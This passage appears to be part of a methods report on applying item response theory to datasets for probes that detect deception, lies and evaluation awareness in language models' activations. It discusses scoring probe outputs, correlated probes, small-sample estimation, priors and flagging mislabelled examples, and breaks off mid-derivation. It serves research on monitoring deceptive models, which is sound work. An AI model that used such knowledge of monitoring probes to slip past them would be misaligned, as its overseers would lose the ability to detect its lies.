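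When human annotators take the test, the correct labels may be unknown. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the labels along with the abilities and difficulties. The method starts with the majority vote on each item, then alternates between using the current labels to update the abilities and difficulties and using those to update the labels. An annotator's estimated ability therefore measures agreement with a consensus that gives more weight to abler annotators. On most of six datasets, the estimates correlated highly with those from models that had the true labels. But if most annotators share a misconception, the method will probably treat their wrong labels as correct and give lower ability estimates to annotators who disagree.

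### Easy for one, hard for another

The best direct comparison of people and machines on the same items comes from Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*. They had answers from about 1,000 people on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether a phrase from a film review is positive. For each task they trained 1,000 small LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and fitted separate 1PL models to the people's answers and the networks' answers.

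The difficulties estimated from people and from networks had a rank correlation of 0.41 on the sentence task and 0.33 on the review task. With a more complex network, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.39. When the researchers split the people into two halves, the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.99 on both tasks, so noise in the human estimates does not explain the difference between people and networks. The table gives the difficulty ranks of four items on which people and networks disagreed strongly, with 1 as the easiest.

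| Item | Correct label | Rank for people | Rank for LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs play in snow; a cat sleeps on the floor | Contradiction | 168 | 1 |
| A girl unwraps an item; she will find out what is under the paper | Entailment | 55 | 172 |
| A review that recommends a film by naming only its star, Anthony Hopkins | Positive | 9 | 103 |
| A review that calls a film "stultifyingly contrived" but adequate for a sleepy afternoon | Negative | 128 | 46 |

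Many people labelled the pair about the dogs and the cat "neutral", presumably because both scenes could happen at once. The networks could probably label it correctly just from the mismatch between the words. The Hopkins review was harder for the networks than for people, since it has few positive words and depends on knowing who he is.

Probing datasets should produce similar reversals. "The city of Bishkek is not in Kyrgyzstan" is easy for a person with an atlas to label but hard for a probe that has learned familiar word pairings. In an instruction pair, a person who reads only the shared reply has to guess which instruction came before it, while a probe can detect a trace of the instruction in the model's activations. So human difficulty is a poor guide to which examples will be hard for a probe, though human answers are still useful for checking the labels.

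To learn how examples work as a test of probes, we need a response matrix whose respondents are probes. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted an item response model to probe outputs on a concept or deception dataset. The closest is *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses 14 detectors of machine-written text as respondents and 32,000 texts, half of them written by people, as items. The detectors use the text itself or the probabilities that a language model gives its words, whereas probes use hidden activations. But the response matrix has the same form, and some of the same problems arise.

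### Making probes that differ

*β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) describes a basic method that works for any group of classifiers. They are all trained on a training set, and the probability each one gives to the correct label is recorded for every test example. When the classifiers are probes, much of the work is making them differ enough to reveal anything about the examples.

The simplest way to get respondents of varied ability is to vary their training data. Lalor and colleagues trained networks on sets of different sizes and replaced some labels with wrong ones, which produced a wide range of ability. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of transcripts used to train lie-detection probes on four language models. These probes are small neural networks that receive the text of the query and reply as well as the model's activations. With access to one hidden layer, their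 average AUROC rose only from 0.92 with 100 transcripts to 0.98 with 3,000. Most of these probes would rank most pairs correctly, so the matrix would consist largely of ones.

Changing the kind of lie a probe is trained on has a larger effect. In the same study, probes with the most data and access had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. A matrix that included probes trained on several kinds of lie would contain many more errors, and those errors might be more informative about the examples.

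An analyst can also vary the layer and the tokens that a probe reads. Donnelly and colleagues built ten linear probes for evaluation awareness from one base model. Four are differences between average activations, each computed from one to sixteen prompt pairs, and six are trained classifiers. The researchers read the probes at eleven positions, from the start of the user's message to sixteen tokens into the reply. Treating each combination of probe and position as a respondent would give 110 rows from one model. Averaging activations over the whole reply, as Goyal and colleagues do, would add another variant.

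*A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports the highest score across layers and uses those same scores to select the layer. For a response matrix, it is safer to choose the layer using separate examples or to give each layer its own row.

Changes to the prompt, by contrast, change the item. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) presents "The city of Paris is in France" both alone and after questions such as whether the statement is correct. Each version should have its own column until somebody measures how well difficulty and discrimination agree across prompt templates. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that discrimination for the same questions in different languages had an average rank correlation of only about 0.10. Agreement may be better across prompt templates, because adding a question before a statement changes less than translating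 it.

The mix of probes matters as well as their number. Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) warn in *Item Response Theory for NLP* that the choice of population is often arbitrary for AI systems, and that one system's estimated ability depends on which others are in the table. If an analyst adds fifty weak probes and resets the average ability to 0, every example's estimated difficulty rises, although no example has changed.

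### Grading only unseen examples

A linear probe can fit its training examples perfectly, even the mislabelled ones, so grading it on them would make them all look easy. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024) describes an earlier method with this weakness. The method trains networks on subsets of the training data, with some labels flipped, then uses them to label all of the training examples. Some of their answers reflect memorised labels, and a network that memorised a flipped label will get that example wrong however easy it is.

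One solution is to fix a test set that no probe trains on. Every probe then answers every item in that set, but the analysis covers only the test set. To examine the training examples too, the analyst can divide the data into five parts, train on four and grade the fifth, and rotate until each example has been graded once. A small drawback is that each row then combines the answers of five slightly different probes.

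Either design has to keep related examples in the same part of the data. Otherwise a probe could train on one version of an example and be tested on a near-copy. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* keeps all attempts at one problem in the same part, and Goyal and colleagues divide their data by statement. In a deception dataset, both members of a matched pair belong in the same part, as do all templated versions of a statement.

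Repeated random splits leave gaps in the response matrix. Goyal and colleagues redraw their split for each of eight data seeds and put 30% of the statements in the test set each time. If the draws are independent, a statement is tested in 2.4 of the eight splits on average, and about 6% of statements are never tested (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). Item response models can handle empty cells, but they can't produce an estimate for a statement with no answers.

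For each probe and example, the analyst should save the raw score along with the label, model, layer, token pooling, training set and seed. Saving only each probe's total would discard the pattern of errors. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, illustrate this with a made-up test of five items, on which three respondents each get three right. Under a fitted 3PL model, their expected totals are 3.46, 3.17 and 3.06, because they solved different items. Raw scores also let the analyst change the scoring rule later without retraining any probes.

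### Right at a cut-off, right in a pair, or a matter of degree

There are three reasonable ways to turn a probe's numerical output into a response. The table shows two invented probes on two deceptive and two honest replies. The "credit" columns give the probability that each probe assigned to the correct label.

| Reply | Score, probe A | Score, probe B | Right at 0.5, A | Right at 0.5, B | Credit, A | Credit, B |
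|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Deceptive 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Honest 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Honest 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If answers are marked correct or incorrect at a cut-off of 0.5, probe A gets everything right and probe B misses both lies. Yet B scores both lies above every honest reply, so lowering its cut-off to 0.35 would fix every error. If many probes in a matrix have cut-offs that are too high, all the deceptive examples will look hard and all the honest ones easy. Cooney and colleagues corrected the cut-off of the best-known deception probe. In a response matrix, their correction would change nearly a quarter of that probe's cells for role-playing lies from 1 to 0.

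Zhao and colleagues gave each detector the cut-off that maximised its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate over the whole benchmark. This puts the detectors on a similar footing, but one cut-off may not suit every kind of text. On scientific abstracts, one detector had an AUROC of 0.614, so its scores carried some information. But its F1 score, which combines the share of machine-written texts it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was only 0.046, so it must have missed nearly all the machine-written abstracts. An item response model would record those abstracts as hard for that detector, although the cut-off may explain many of the misses.

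In **pair ranking**, an item is one deceptive example and one honest example, and the response is 1 if the probe scores the deceptive one higher. The average response over all possible pairs, with a tie counting as half, is the AUROC. Both probes in the table rank all four pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 1. This method needs no cut-off, but when a pair is hard, you can't tell from the response which of its two replies made it hard. The number of pairs also grows quickly. The role-playing set of 371 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive reply, has 371 × 371 = 137,641 possible pairs. Each reply appears in 371 of them, which violates local independence.

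Keeping only the matched pairs reduces the 137,641 items to 371 and uses each reply once. The average is no longer the AUROC of the whole dataset, because it leaves out comparisons between scenarios. A probe whose scores vary with the topic could rank every matched pair correctly and still have a poor overall AUROC. A 3PL with a floor of 0.5 would account for guessing, which gets half of the pairs right, but it cannot represent a probe that does worse than chance, as the one Natarajan and colleagues tested did on one set.

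**Continuous credit.** The remaining option keeps the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. For a deceptive example this is the probe's score, and for an honest one it is 1 minus the score. A logistic model for right and wrong answers does not fit such responses, so Chen and colleagues developed β³-IRT. It treats the response p of probe i to example j as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters:

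p_ij ~ Beta(α_ij, β_ij)

α_ij = (θ_i / δ_j)^(a_j)

β_ij = ((1 − θ_i) / (1 − δ_j))^(a_j)

Ability θ and difficulty δ both lie between 0 and 1, and discrimination a can be any number. The average of a beta distribution is α / (α + β), which gives the expected response:

E[p_ij] = 1 / (1 + (δ_j / (1 − δ_j))^(a_j) × (θ_i / (1 − θ_i))^(−a_j))

The expected response is the logistic function of a times the difference between the log-odds of θ and the log-odds of δ, which is the 2PL formula on a different scale. For a probe with θ = 0.8 and an example with δ = 0.5, the expected response is 0.80 when a = 1, 0.94 when a = 2, and 0.67 when a = 0.5. When a = −1, it is 0.20. A negative a means that stronger probes do worse on the example than weaker ones, which can indicate a wrong label.

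The original scale allows curves that the ordinary 2PL cannot produce. When *a* is above 1, the curve is S-shaped. When *a* is between 0 and 1, the curve is steep near the ends and flat in the middle, so the example distinguishes better among very weak or very strong probes than among average ones. The model is also ambiguous, because a high response could come from a strong probe and a positive *a* or from a weak probe and a negative *a*. Chen and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by starting from the assumption that *a* is probably near 1.

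Continuous scoring rewards confidence, which can greatly change how classifiers rank. Chen and colleagues fitted β³-IRT to 12 classifiers that distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s, on a test set in which they had flipped some labels. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, and logistic regression had almost the same accuracy (77.5% and 77.75%) and AUROC (0.79 and 0.794). But AdaBoost's ability was 0.49, the lowest of the nine classifiers reported, and logistic regression's was 0.80. AdaBoost's probabilities stayed close to 0.5 even when it was right. Across the nine, ability had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the average response and only 0.35 with AUROC.

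This is a serious drawback for probes, because many do not produce meaningful probabilities. A difference-of-means probe gives a position along a direction, which the analyst has to convert into a probability using separate examples. The probe's estimated ability then depends partly on the quality of the conversion. Matched pairs are probably the best starting point when a dataset has them, since they avoid both the conversion and the cut-off. If a probe will monitor a deployed model, its cut-off also needs testing, so it makes sense to score at the cut-off the monitor will use.

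### When each model writes its own lies

All of this assumes that the probes are scored on the same items, which is often not the case with on-policy data from several language models. Goyal and colleagues study four models, each with about 450 statements and its own 6–12 transcripts per statement. The usable statements can also differ between models, because a false reply counts as a lie only if the model otherwise answers correctly. Outside the training setting, Gemma has data for one kind of lie and Mistral for two others.

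With only the text of the query and reply, the probes in that study had an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma's transcripts and 0.78 on Mistral's. Gemma's probes may have been better, or Gemma's lies may have been more obvious. An item response model cannot separate these explanations when the two sets of probes share no items.

The cleanest design is to analyse one language model at a time. All its probes are applied to the same replies, and they differ only in training data, layer, pooling and seed. However, the difficulties then apply only to that model. An example that is hard for every Llama probe may be easy for probes on Qwen.

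Another option is to feed the same off-policy text to every model. This gives a complete matrix, but each probe is then applied to a model reading a lie that the model didn't write. Since the effect of off-policy text varies between behaviours, the difficulties might not apply to lies that the models generate.

An analyst can also treat each question as an item and let each language model write its own replies. If each model gives several replies per question, the response is the share of them that the probe classifies correctly, and an IRT model for continuous responses can use these shares. This approach assumes that different models' lies in reply to the same question are about equally hard to detect. If one model answers a question about Bishkek with a one-word lie and another with a false paragraph, the question's estimated difficulty averages the difficulty of detecting two different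 kinds of lie.

A mixed design uses on-policy replies for most items and adds a smaller set of shared texts, called anchor items, to put the models on one scale. The analyst has to check that the anchor items are equally hard for probes of equal ability on every model. Someone also has to write and label these texts and run them through every model.

### When the probes are near-copies

Item response models usually assume that respondents answer independently, apart from what their abilities and the items explain. In *Item Response Theory based Ensemble in Machine Learning*, Chen and Ahn (2019) explicitly assume that classifiers make their decisions independently given the training data, so the probabilities of all the responses can be multiplied together. This assumption is doubtful because they train their classifiers on random resamples of one dataset, and two classifiers that learned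 from the same unusual examples may well make the same mistakes.

Probes are likely to break the assumption badly. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that when concept directions are computed using randomly sampled examples, their variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The typical difference between repeated fits shrinks with the square root of N, so ten times as many examples cut it to about a third. A hundred probes trained on large fresh samples may therefore be nearly identical.

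Goyal and colleagues run each setting 64 times, combining eight data seeds with eight probe-training seeds. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates roughly how many independent respondents these runs represent. If the errors of k probes have an average correlation of r, the probes count as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) respondents. With r = 0.1, 64 runs count as about 9 respondents, and with r = 0.5 they count as about 2. Their design also links the access levels, because a probe with more access contains frozen parts of the probes with less. Counting all these runs as separate respondents would make the item estimates look much more precise than they are.

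The simplest remedy is to average over seeds, giving each setting one row. This loses little information but leaves fewer rows. Training the probes on separate examples removes another source of shared errors. A pool of 3,000 transcripts could supply 20 probes with 150 each, and Goyal and colleagues' results with 100 transcripts suggest that such probes would still work fairly well. Flipping some training labels creates more variety, but a probe weakened by random label errors may fail on different examples from one that has learned the wrong concept.

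Probes trained on different datasets should have less similar errors, but they may also differ in more than one ability. One of Zhao and colleagues' text detectors had an AUROC of 0.876 on scientific abstracts but 0.511 on restaurant and shop reviews, and the researchers used five abilities per detector. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that a 2PL with positive discriminations ranks respondents in the same order on every item. Its own model gives each respondent and each item a position on a map, and the distance between them affects the chance of success. This model can represent a probe that is good at detecting one kind of lie and bad at detecting another, but it has many more parameters to estimate.

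Probes trained on separate data still share a language model. If that model represents an honest reply much as it represents its lies, all its probes may misclassify that reply. Adding probes from other models would help, but each new model again raises the problem of finding common items. A practical compromise is to fit the item response model separately for each of several language models, using shared texts, and then compare the difficulties. If an example's difficulty is similar across models, that difficulty probably comes from the example and not from one model's representation of it.

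## Estimating difficulty and discrimination from few respondents

Educational tests tend to have thousands of test-takers, but an analyst of a probing dataset may have only a few dozen probes, many of them trained on similar data. A sample this small is often enough to tell which items are hard, though rarely enough to tell how well a particular item separates good probes from bad ones.

### Six probes and four items

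The table shows invented results for six probes on four items, where 1 means a correct answer. An analyst can calculate the last two rows without an item response model.

| Probe | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
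| Pass rate | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.00 | |

The pass rate is the share of probes that got the item right. The item-rest correlation is the correlation between the probes' answers to one item and their scores on the other three. The score excludes the item itself because the item would otherwise correlate partly with itself.

Items 2 and 4 have the same pass rate but relate very differently to scores on the other items. The probes that passed item 2 scored 2, 3 and 2 on the other items, and those that failed it all scored 1. The probes that passed item 4 scored 3, 2 and 0 on the others, and those that failed it scored 3, 1 and 1. Both item 4 groups average 1.67, so the correlation between passing item 4 and the score on the other items is zero.

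Six probes are far too few to conclude that item 4 is useless. If probe F had failed it, the correlation would have been 0.53 instead of 0. Probes D and E gave identical answers. If they are the same probe trained with two random seeds, the table effectively has five respondents.

A 2PL fit turns the pass rate into a difficulty on the same scale as the probes' abilities, and the correlation into a discrimination. A probe's estimated ability then depends on the summed discriminations of the items it got right, rather than on how many it got right. Probes A and C both have three correct answers, but A passed item 3 where C passed item 4. Item 3 correlates more strongly with the rest of the test, so a 2PL would probably place A above C. If the discriminations are wrong, this weighting makes the ability estimates worse than a simple count.

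### How the fitting works

A 2PL model for N respondents and M items has N + 2M unknowns, with one ability per respondent and a difficulty and a discrimination per item (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026). The invented table has 14 unknowns and only 24 answers. An analyst could estimate all 14 at once by choosing the values that make the observed table most probable. But each ability would then be estimated from only four answers, and its error would carry over into the item estimates.

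Marginal maximum likelihood, the traditional method, postpones the abilities. It treats each one as a random draw from a population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution, and averages over the values it might have. *py-irt* (2022), the paper on a Python library for item response models, describes the version that Bock and Aitkin published in 1981. It works roughly like this:

1. Start with a guess at every item's difficulty and discrimination.
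2. For each respondent, calculate how probable each level of ability is, given the answers and the current item parameters.
3. Re-estimate the item parameters, counting each respondent partly at every level of ability in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the item parameters settle, then hold them fixed and estimate the abilities.

Suppose, to keep step 2 simple, that ability can only be −1, 0 or 1, with a quarter of probes at −1, half at 0 and a quarter at 1. A probe gets two items right, both with a = 1.5 and b = 0. The chance of this is 0.03 at the lowest level, 0.25 at the middle and 0.67 at the top. Weighting these chances by the share of probes at each level, then rescaling them to sum to 1, gives probabilities of about 0.03, 0.42 and 0.56 that the probe is at each level. The probe is probably at the top level, but step 3 still counts it at the middle level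 with a weight of 0.42.

In their review of item response theory, Chen and colleagues adopt this random-sampling view, which they consider probably the more widely accepted one. They note that the two methods approach the same answer as the numbers of respondents and items both become large, but an analyst with forty probes can't rely on that. Random sampling is also an awkward assumption here. The analyst chooses the layers and training sets deliberately, so the probes don't come from any obvious population.

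The answers alone do not determine the scale. For example, a probe with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0 and a = 1.5 give a(θ − b) = 1.5. Multiplying θ and b by 10, adding 50 to each, and dividing a by 10 puts the probe at 60, the item at 50, and a at 0.15, but a(θ − b) is still 1.5. Rescaling all probes and items this way therefore leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The usual convention fixes the scale by setting the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

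Scaling ability to a standard deviation of 1 affects discrimination as well as difficulty. If one group of probes has half the spread in ability of another, scaling both groups this way makes each item's discrimination half as large in the narrower group. An item that discriminates well will therefore look weak if the probes are nearly identical in ability.

### Perfect splits and priors

Item 2 in the invented table divides the probes perfectly, so no finite value of its discrimination, a, gives the best fit in a 2PL. Suppose the three probes that passed it have θ = 1, the three that failed have θ = −1, and b = 0. The probability of the six observed answers is then (1/(1 + e^(−a)))^6, which keeps rising as a increases, as the second column of the next table shows.

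Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain the same problem in their study of safety benchmarks: when an item splits the respondents perfectly, the curve fits better the closer it gets to a vertical step. Items that nearly every respondent passes or fails cause a similar problem, since their estimated difficulty drifts towards minus or plus infinity. Both problems are more common in small samples. A mediocre item can easily split six probes perfectly by luck, but hardly ever a thousand.

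The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution that states which parameter values are plausible before anyone looks at the answers. The fitting procedure multiplies the probability of the answers by the prior and looks for the peak of the product. The last column uses a log-normal prior, which allows only positive discriminations and here has its median at 1. (The logarithm of a has a standard deviation of 0.5.)

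| Discrimination a | Probability of the six answers | Probability × prior density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.122 |
| 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.00002 |

The estimate is now about 1.2 instead of infinity, but with six probes it depends mostly on the prior. If sixty probes split just as cleanly, thirty on each side, the estimate would rise to about 3.5, because more evidence would outweigh the same prior.

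Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item's intercept. The intercept, d, comes from writing a(θ − b) as aθ + d, so b = −d/a. An item with d = 0.5 has b = −0.5 if a is 1, but b = −5 if a is 0.1. A poorly estimated discrimination can therefore produce an implausible difficulty for an item with an ordinary pass rate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* uses normal priors on both item and respondent parameters for stability when items far outnumber respondents.

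### Do the discriminations survive a second sample?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their priors by randomly splitting their language models into two halves and fitting a separate 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. They repeated this for ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Retained without priors | Retained with priors |
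|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

On two benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, without priors, most of the apparent quality of the best items was due to chance in which models were sampled. The samples included up to 192 models, several times more than most probe studies could test.

The improvement with priors is real but easy to overrate, because a prior pulls extreme values in both halves towards the same centre. This raises retention whether or not the items are ranked correctly. An extremely tight prior would give every item the same discrimination, so retention would be 100% even though the estimates would contain no information about how the items differ in discrimination.

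Chance alone also produces respectable retention. Suppose 371 items, the number of role-playing scenarios in the best-known deception test set, all have a true discrimination of exactly 1. With 40 independent probes, the standard error of each estimate is at least 0.42. The 25 highest estimates would average about 1.8 by chance, and the same items would average about 1 in a fresh set of probes. Retention would be roughly 55%, even though no item is better than any other. A retention figure is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind, and it is best reported with the rank correlation between the two halves.

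Separate evidence suggests that the safety items differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the 1PL and 2PL with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. It rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10^(−109). The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter, also favoured the 2PL on all eight. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty per parameter is the natural logarithm of the sample size (about 5.1 points for 170 models), favoured the 1PL on seven.

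The researchers discount the BIC result, which they attribute to the heavy penalty on 200 to 1,300 extra parameters. They also point out that fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. They are probably right that the items do not discriminate equally, though some of that spread must be estimation error. But showing that discriminations vary is much easier than estimating each one accurately, and only accurate estimates help in deciding which examples to keep.

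Models with more parameters did worse. A 3PL, which adds a guessing floor for each item, improved the AIC on only one benchmark. Adding a ceiling as well meant estimating up to about 5,000 parameters from about 170 response patterns. On several benchmarks this larger model fitted worse than the smaller one it contains, which means the fitting had failed. For matched pairs of replies, fixing the guessing floor at 0.5 is safer than estimating one for every pair.

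### The same questions in eleven languages

The most detailed evidence on which parameters are stable comes from *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a study of translated benchmarks by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard. They tested 102 language models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in seven languages and six subject areas. They fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL separately to each language, and for MMLU to each subject within a language. If item parameters were properties of the questions alone, their estimates should have been similar in every language.

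Kendall's W measures how closely the languages agree in ranking the items, and is 1 when every language ranks them identically. On MGSM, W was 0.544 for difficulty under the 1PL and 0.526 under the 2PL, but only 0.185 for discrimination. Even 0.185 overstates the agreement, because eleven unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.09. The average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 for 1PL difficulty. On MMLU, W for discrimination ranged from 0.134 to 0.319 across subjects, compared with about 0.14 for seven unrelated rankings.

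To check how much of the disagreement between languages came from sampling error, the researchers split the 102 models into two halves of 51 within each language. The 2PL discriminations from the two halves had an average rank correlation of 0.61, with a range of 0.42 to 0.75. The standard correction for doubling the sample implies a reliability of about 0.76 for all 102 models. At that reliability, sampling error could lower a true correlation between languages only from about 0.14 to the observed 0.10, so most of the disagreement must come from something that changes with the language.

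The fitting method also made a large difference to the discrimination estimates. Besides searching for the single most probable set of parameters, the researchers tried variational inference, a faster method that approximates the whole range of plausible values and that *py-irt* offers for large datasets. On the same answers, the two methods had an average rank correlation of 0.93 for 1PL difficulty but 0.13 for 2PL discrimination. Variational inference had pushed the discriminations towards zero. Estimates from two halves of a sample can therefore agree quite well under one method and still disagree with another method's estimates from the full sample.

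The researchers then used the estimates to shorten the benchmark. They kept the half of the items that carried the most information about an average model, and compared the models' ranking on that half with their ranking on the whole benchmark. The table gives median rank correlations for models left out of the fitting. In the last two columns, the items come from one language and the full ranking from another.

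| How they chose the items | MGSM, same language | MMLU, same language | MGSM, new language | MMLU, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL difficulty | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.877 |
| 2PL difficulty only | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.960 | 0.795 |
| 2PL difficulty and discrimination | 0.953 | 0.831 | 0.962 | 0.777 |
| 3PL, all parameters | 0.951 | 0.691 | 0.959 | 0.729 |

Random halves of the items gave about 0.96 on MGSM and 0.70 on MMLU in the same language. Using discrimination to choose items was therefore slightly worse than choosing at random on MGSM, and using the full 3PL was no better than random on MMLU. The problem is worst on MMLU, where each fit had only about 67 items.

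This comparison somewhat favours the simpler model because it treats the full benchmark's ranking as correct, and that ranking weights every question equally, including any faulty ones. Dropping faulty questions could therefore improve the test but lower the correlation. Estimating discrimination is also not always harmful. With more models and with priors, the short tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built matched full benchmark scores more closely than random subsets of the same size did.

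The 1PL may not be needed either. Dhar and colleagues mention in a footnote that choosing items by average accuracy worked about as well, with correlations in a new language of 0.954 on MGSM and 0.879 on MMLU. This is expected because, when every respondent answers every item, the 1PL's difficulties depend only on how many respondents got each item right, so it ranks the items exactly as their pass rates do.

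Even the difficulty of individual questions varied considerably between languages. The researchers tested for differential item functioning between languages. To allow for some languages being harder overall, they used the questions with the most stable ranks as anchors to put each language on the English scale. On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the remaining questions shifted significantly relative to English, with a range of 34% to 63% across languages. On MMLU, the average was 31.8%, with a range of 21% to 69%. Among the questions that shifted, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points.

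These rates may be somewhat too high, because the significance test treats the models as independent and many openly available models are related. Still, a shift of 38 points is large. The closest equivalent for probes is a change of prompt template or of the language model being probed. Anyone who calibrates items in one setting and reuses them in another can expect the general order of difficulty to carry over, but many individual items to change position within it.

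### What a few dozen probes can support

The next table uses the standard 2PL formulas to show how precisely a typical item's parameters could be estimated with different numbers of probes. The item has b = 0 and a = 1, and the probes' abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The margins are approximate 95% ranges calculated as if the abilities were known, so a real fit without priors would be less precise.

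| Independent probes | Pass rate (true value 0.5) | Difficulty (true value 0) | Discrimination (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | ± 0.33 | ± 1.4 | ± 1.7 |
| 40 | ± 0.15 | ± 0.7 | ± 0.8 |
| 170 | ± 0.08 | ± 0.3 | ± 0.4 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.03 | ± 0.14 | ± 0.16 |

With 40 independent probes, the item's estimated discrimination could be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8, which covers nearly everything from a useless item to a very good one. Its estimated pass rate would be between 0.35 and 0.65, which is precise enough to distinguish it from an easy or a very hard item. The first row is more realistic for many probe studies, because 64 training runs whose errors correlate at only 0.1 give about as much information as nine independent probes. Adding more items would make the estimates of the probes' abilities more precise, but it would not help much with each item's own parameters, which would still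 be estimated from one answer per probe.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation tools on response matrices simulated under 18,000 conditions, using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are likely when the respondents are probes. For example, ten probes trained on instruction pairs and ten trained on role-playing may form two separate clusters of ability.

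Related probes are not independent respondents, but probes have two advantages over language models. First, a trained linear probe always gives the same score for the same activations. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same questions to the same language models again, the scored answers changed on a median of 2.8% of items under one automatic judge and 25% under another. Such random changes flatten an item's curve. Second, probe scores carry more detail than right-or-wrong answers, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a model that uses probabilities alongside binary responses.

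No study has established how many probes an item analysis needs. Based on the evidence from benchmarks, a sensible rule is to rely on pass rates and item-rest correlations when there are only a few dozen probes and every probe has answered every item. If some answers are missing, a 1PL is worth fitting because it allows for some items having been answered by stronger probes than others. A 2PL with priors becomes reasonable with a hundred or more probes that really differ, but even then the analyst should treat an individual discrimination estimate as a reason to read the example, not to delete it. Because the 1PL gives every item the same discrimination, an example that strong probes fail and weak ones pass simply looks hard. The item-rest correlation would be negative for such an example, so the report should include it beside the pass rate.

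Anyone who publishes discrimination estimates for a probing dataset should show that they are stable, starting with a split-half test. A random split is too lenient because it can put closely related respondents in both halves. For example, 36 of the 192 models in the safety study came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a random split would nearly always divide them between the halves. The same would happen with probes that differ only in their seed. Keeping all the probes from one training set in the same half is better, because agreement between the halves then shows that an item behaves similarly for different kinds of probe.

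Refitting the same table with a looser prior and with a second estimation method takes minutes, and would have exposed the disagreement that Dhar and colleagues found between their two methods. A simulation can show how much the estimated discriminations would vary if all items discriminated equally. The analyst fits a 1PL to the real table, uses it to generate artificial tables of the same size, and fits a 2PL to those. If the real estimates are no more spread out than the artificial ones, the data contain no usable evidence that the items differ in discrimination. Related probes increase the real spread in a way this simulation leaves out, so the artificial tables should copy their dependence as far as possible, for instance by giving probes from the same training set some of the same errors.

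The choice between a 1PL and a 2PL should depend on how well each predicts results for probes left out of the fitting, because fit to the original sample can be misleading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this when they allowed each language model several abilities. The AIC, which is calculated from the original sample, kept improving up to four abilities, when the fit had about 25,000 parameters for 134 models. Predictions for held-out models improved greatly with the second ability but much less with the fourth. For probes, the held-out group should again be all the probes from one training set or one range of layers, since a near-copy of a probe in the fitting sample is too easy to predict.

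## Using discrimination to find mislabelled and faulty examples

A wrong label tends to give an example negative discrimination, because the probes that detect the concept best are the most likely to be marked wrong on it. In tests on classifiers and language models, lists ranked by signals like this had many faulty items near the top. The lists also contained valid items, so they are better for choosing which examples a person should review than which to delete.

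### What one wrong label does

When there are only two labels, flipping one turns every right answer to that item into a wrong one, and the reverse. The chance of success P becomes 1 − P, which in the 2PL is:

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

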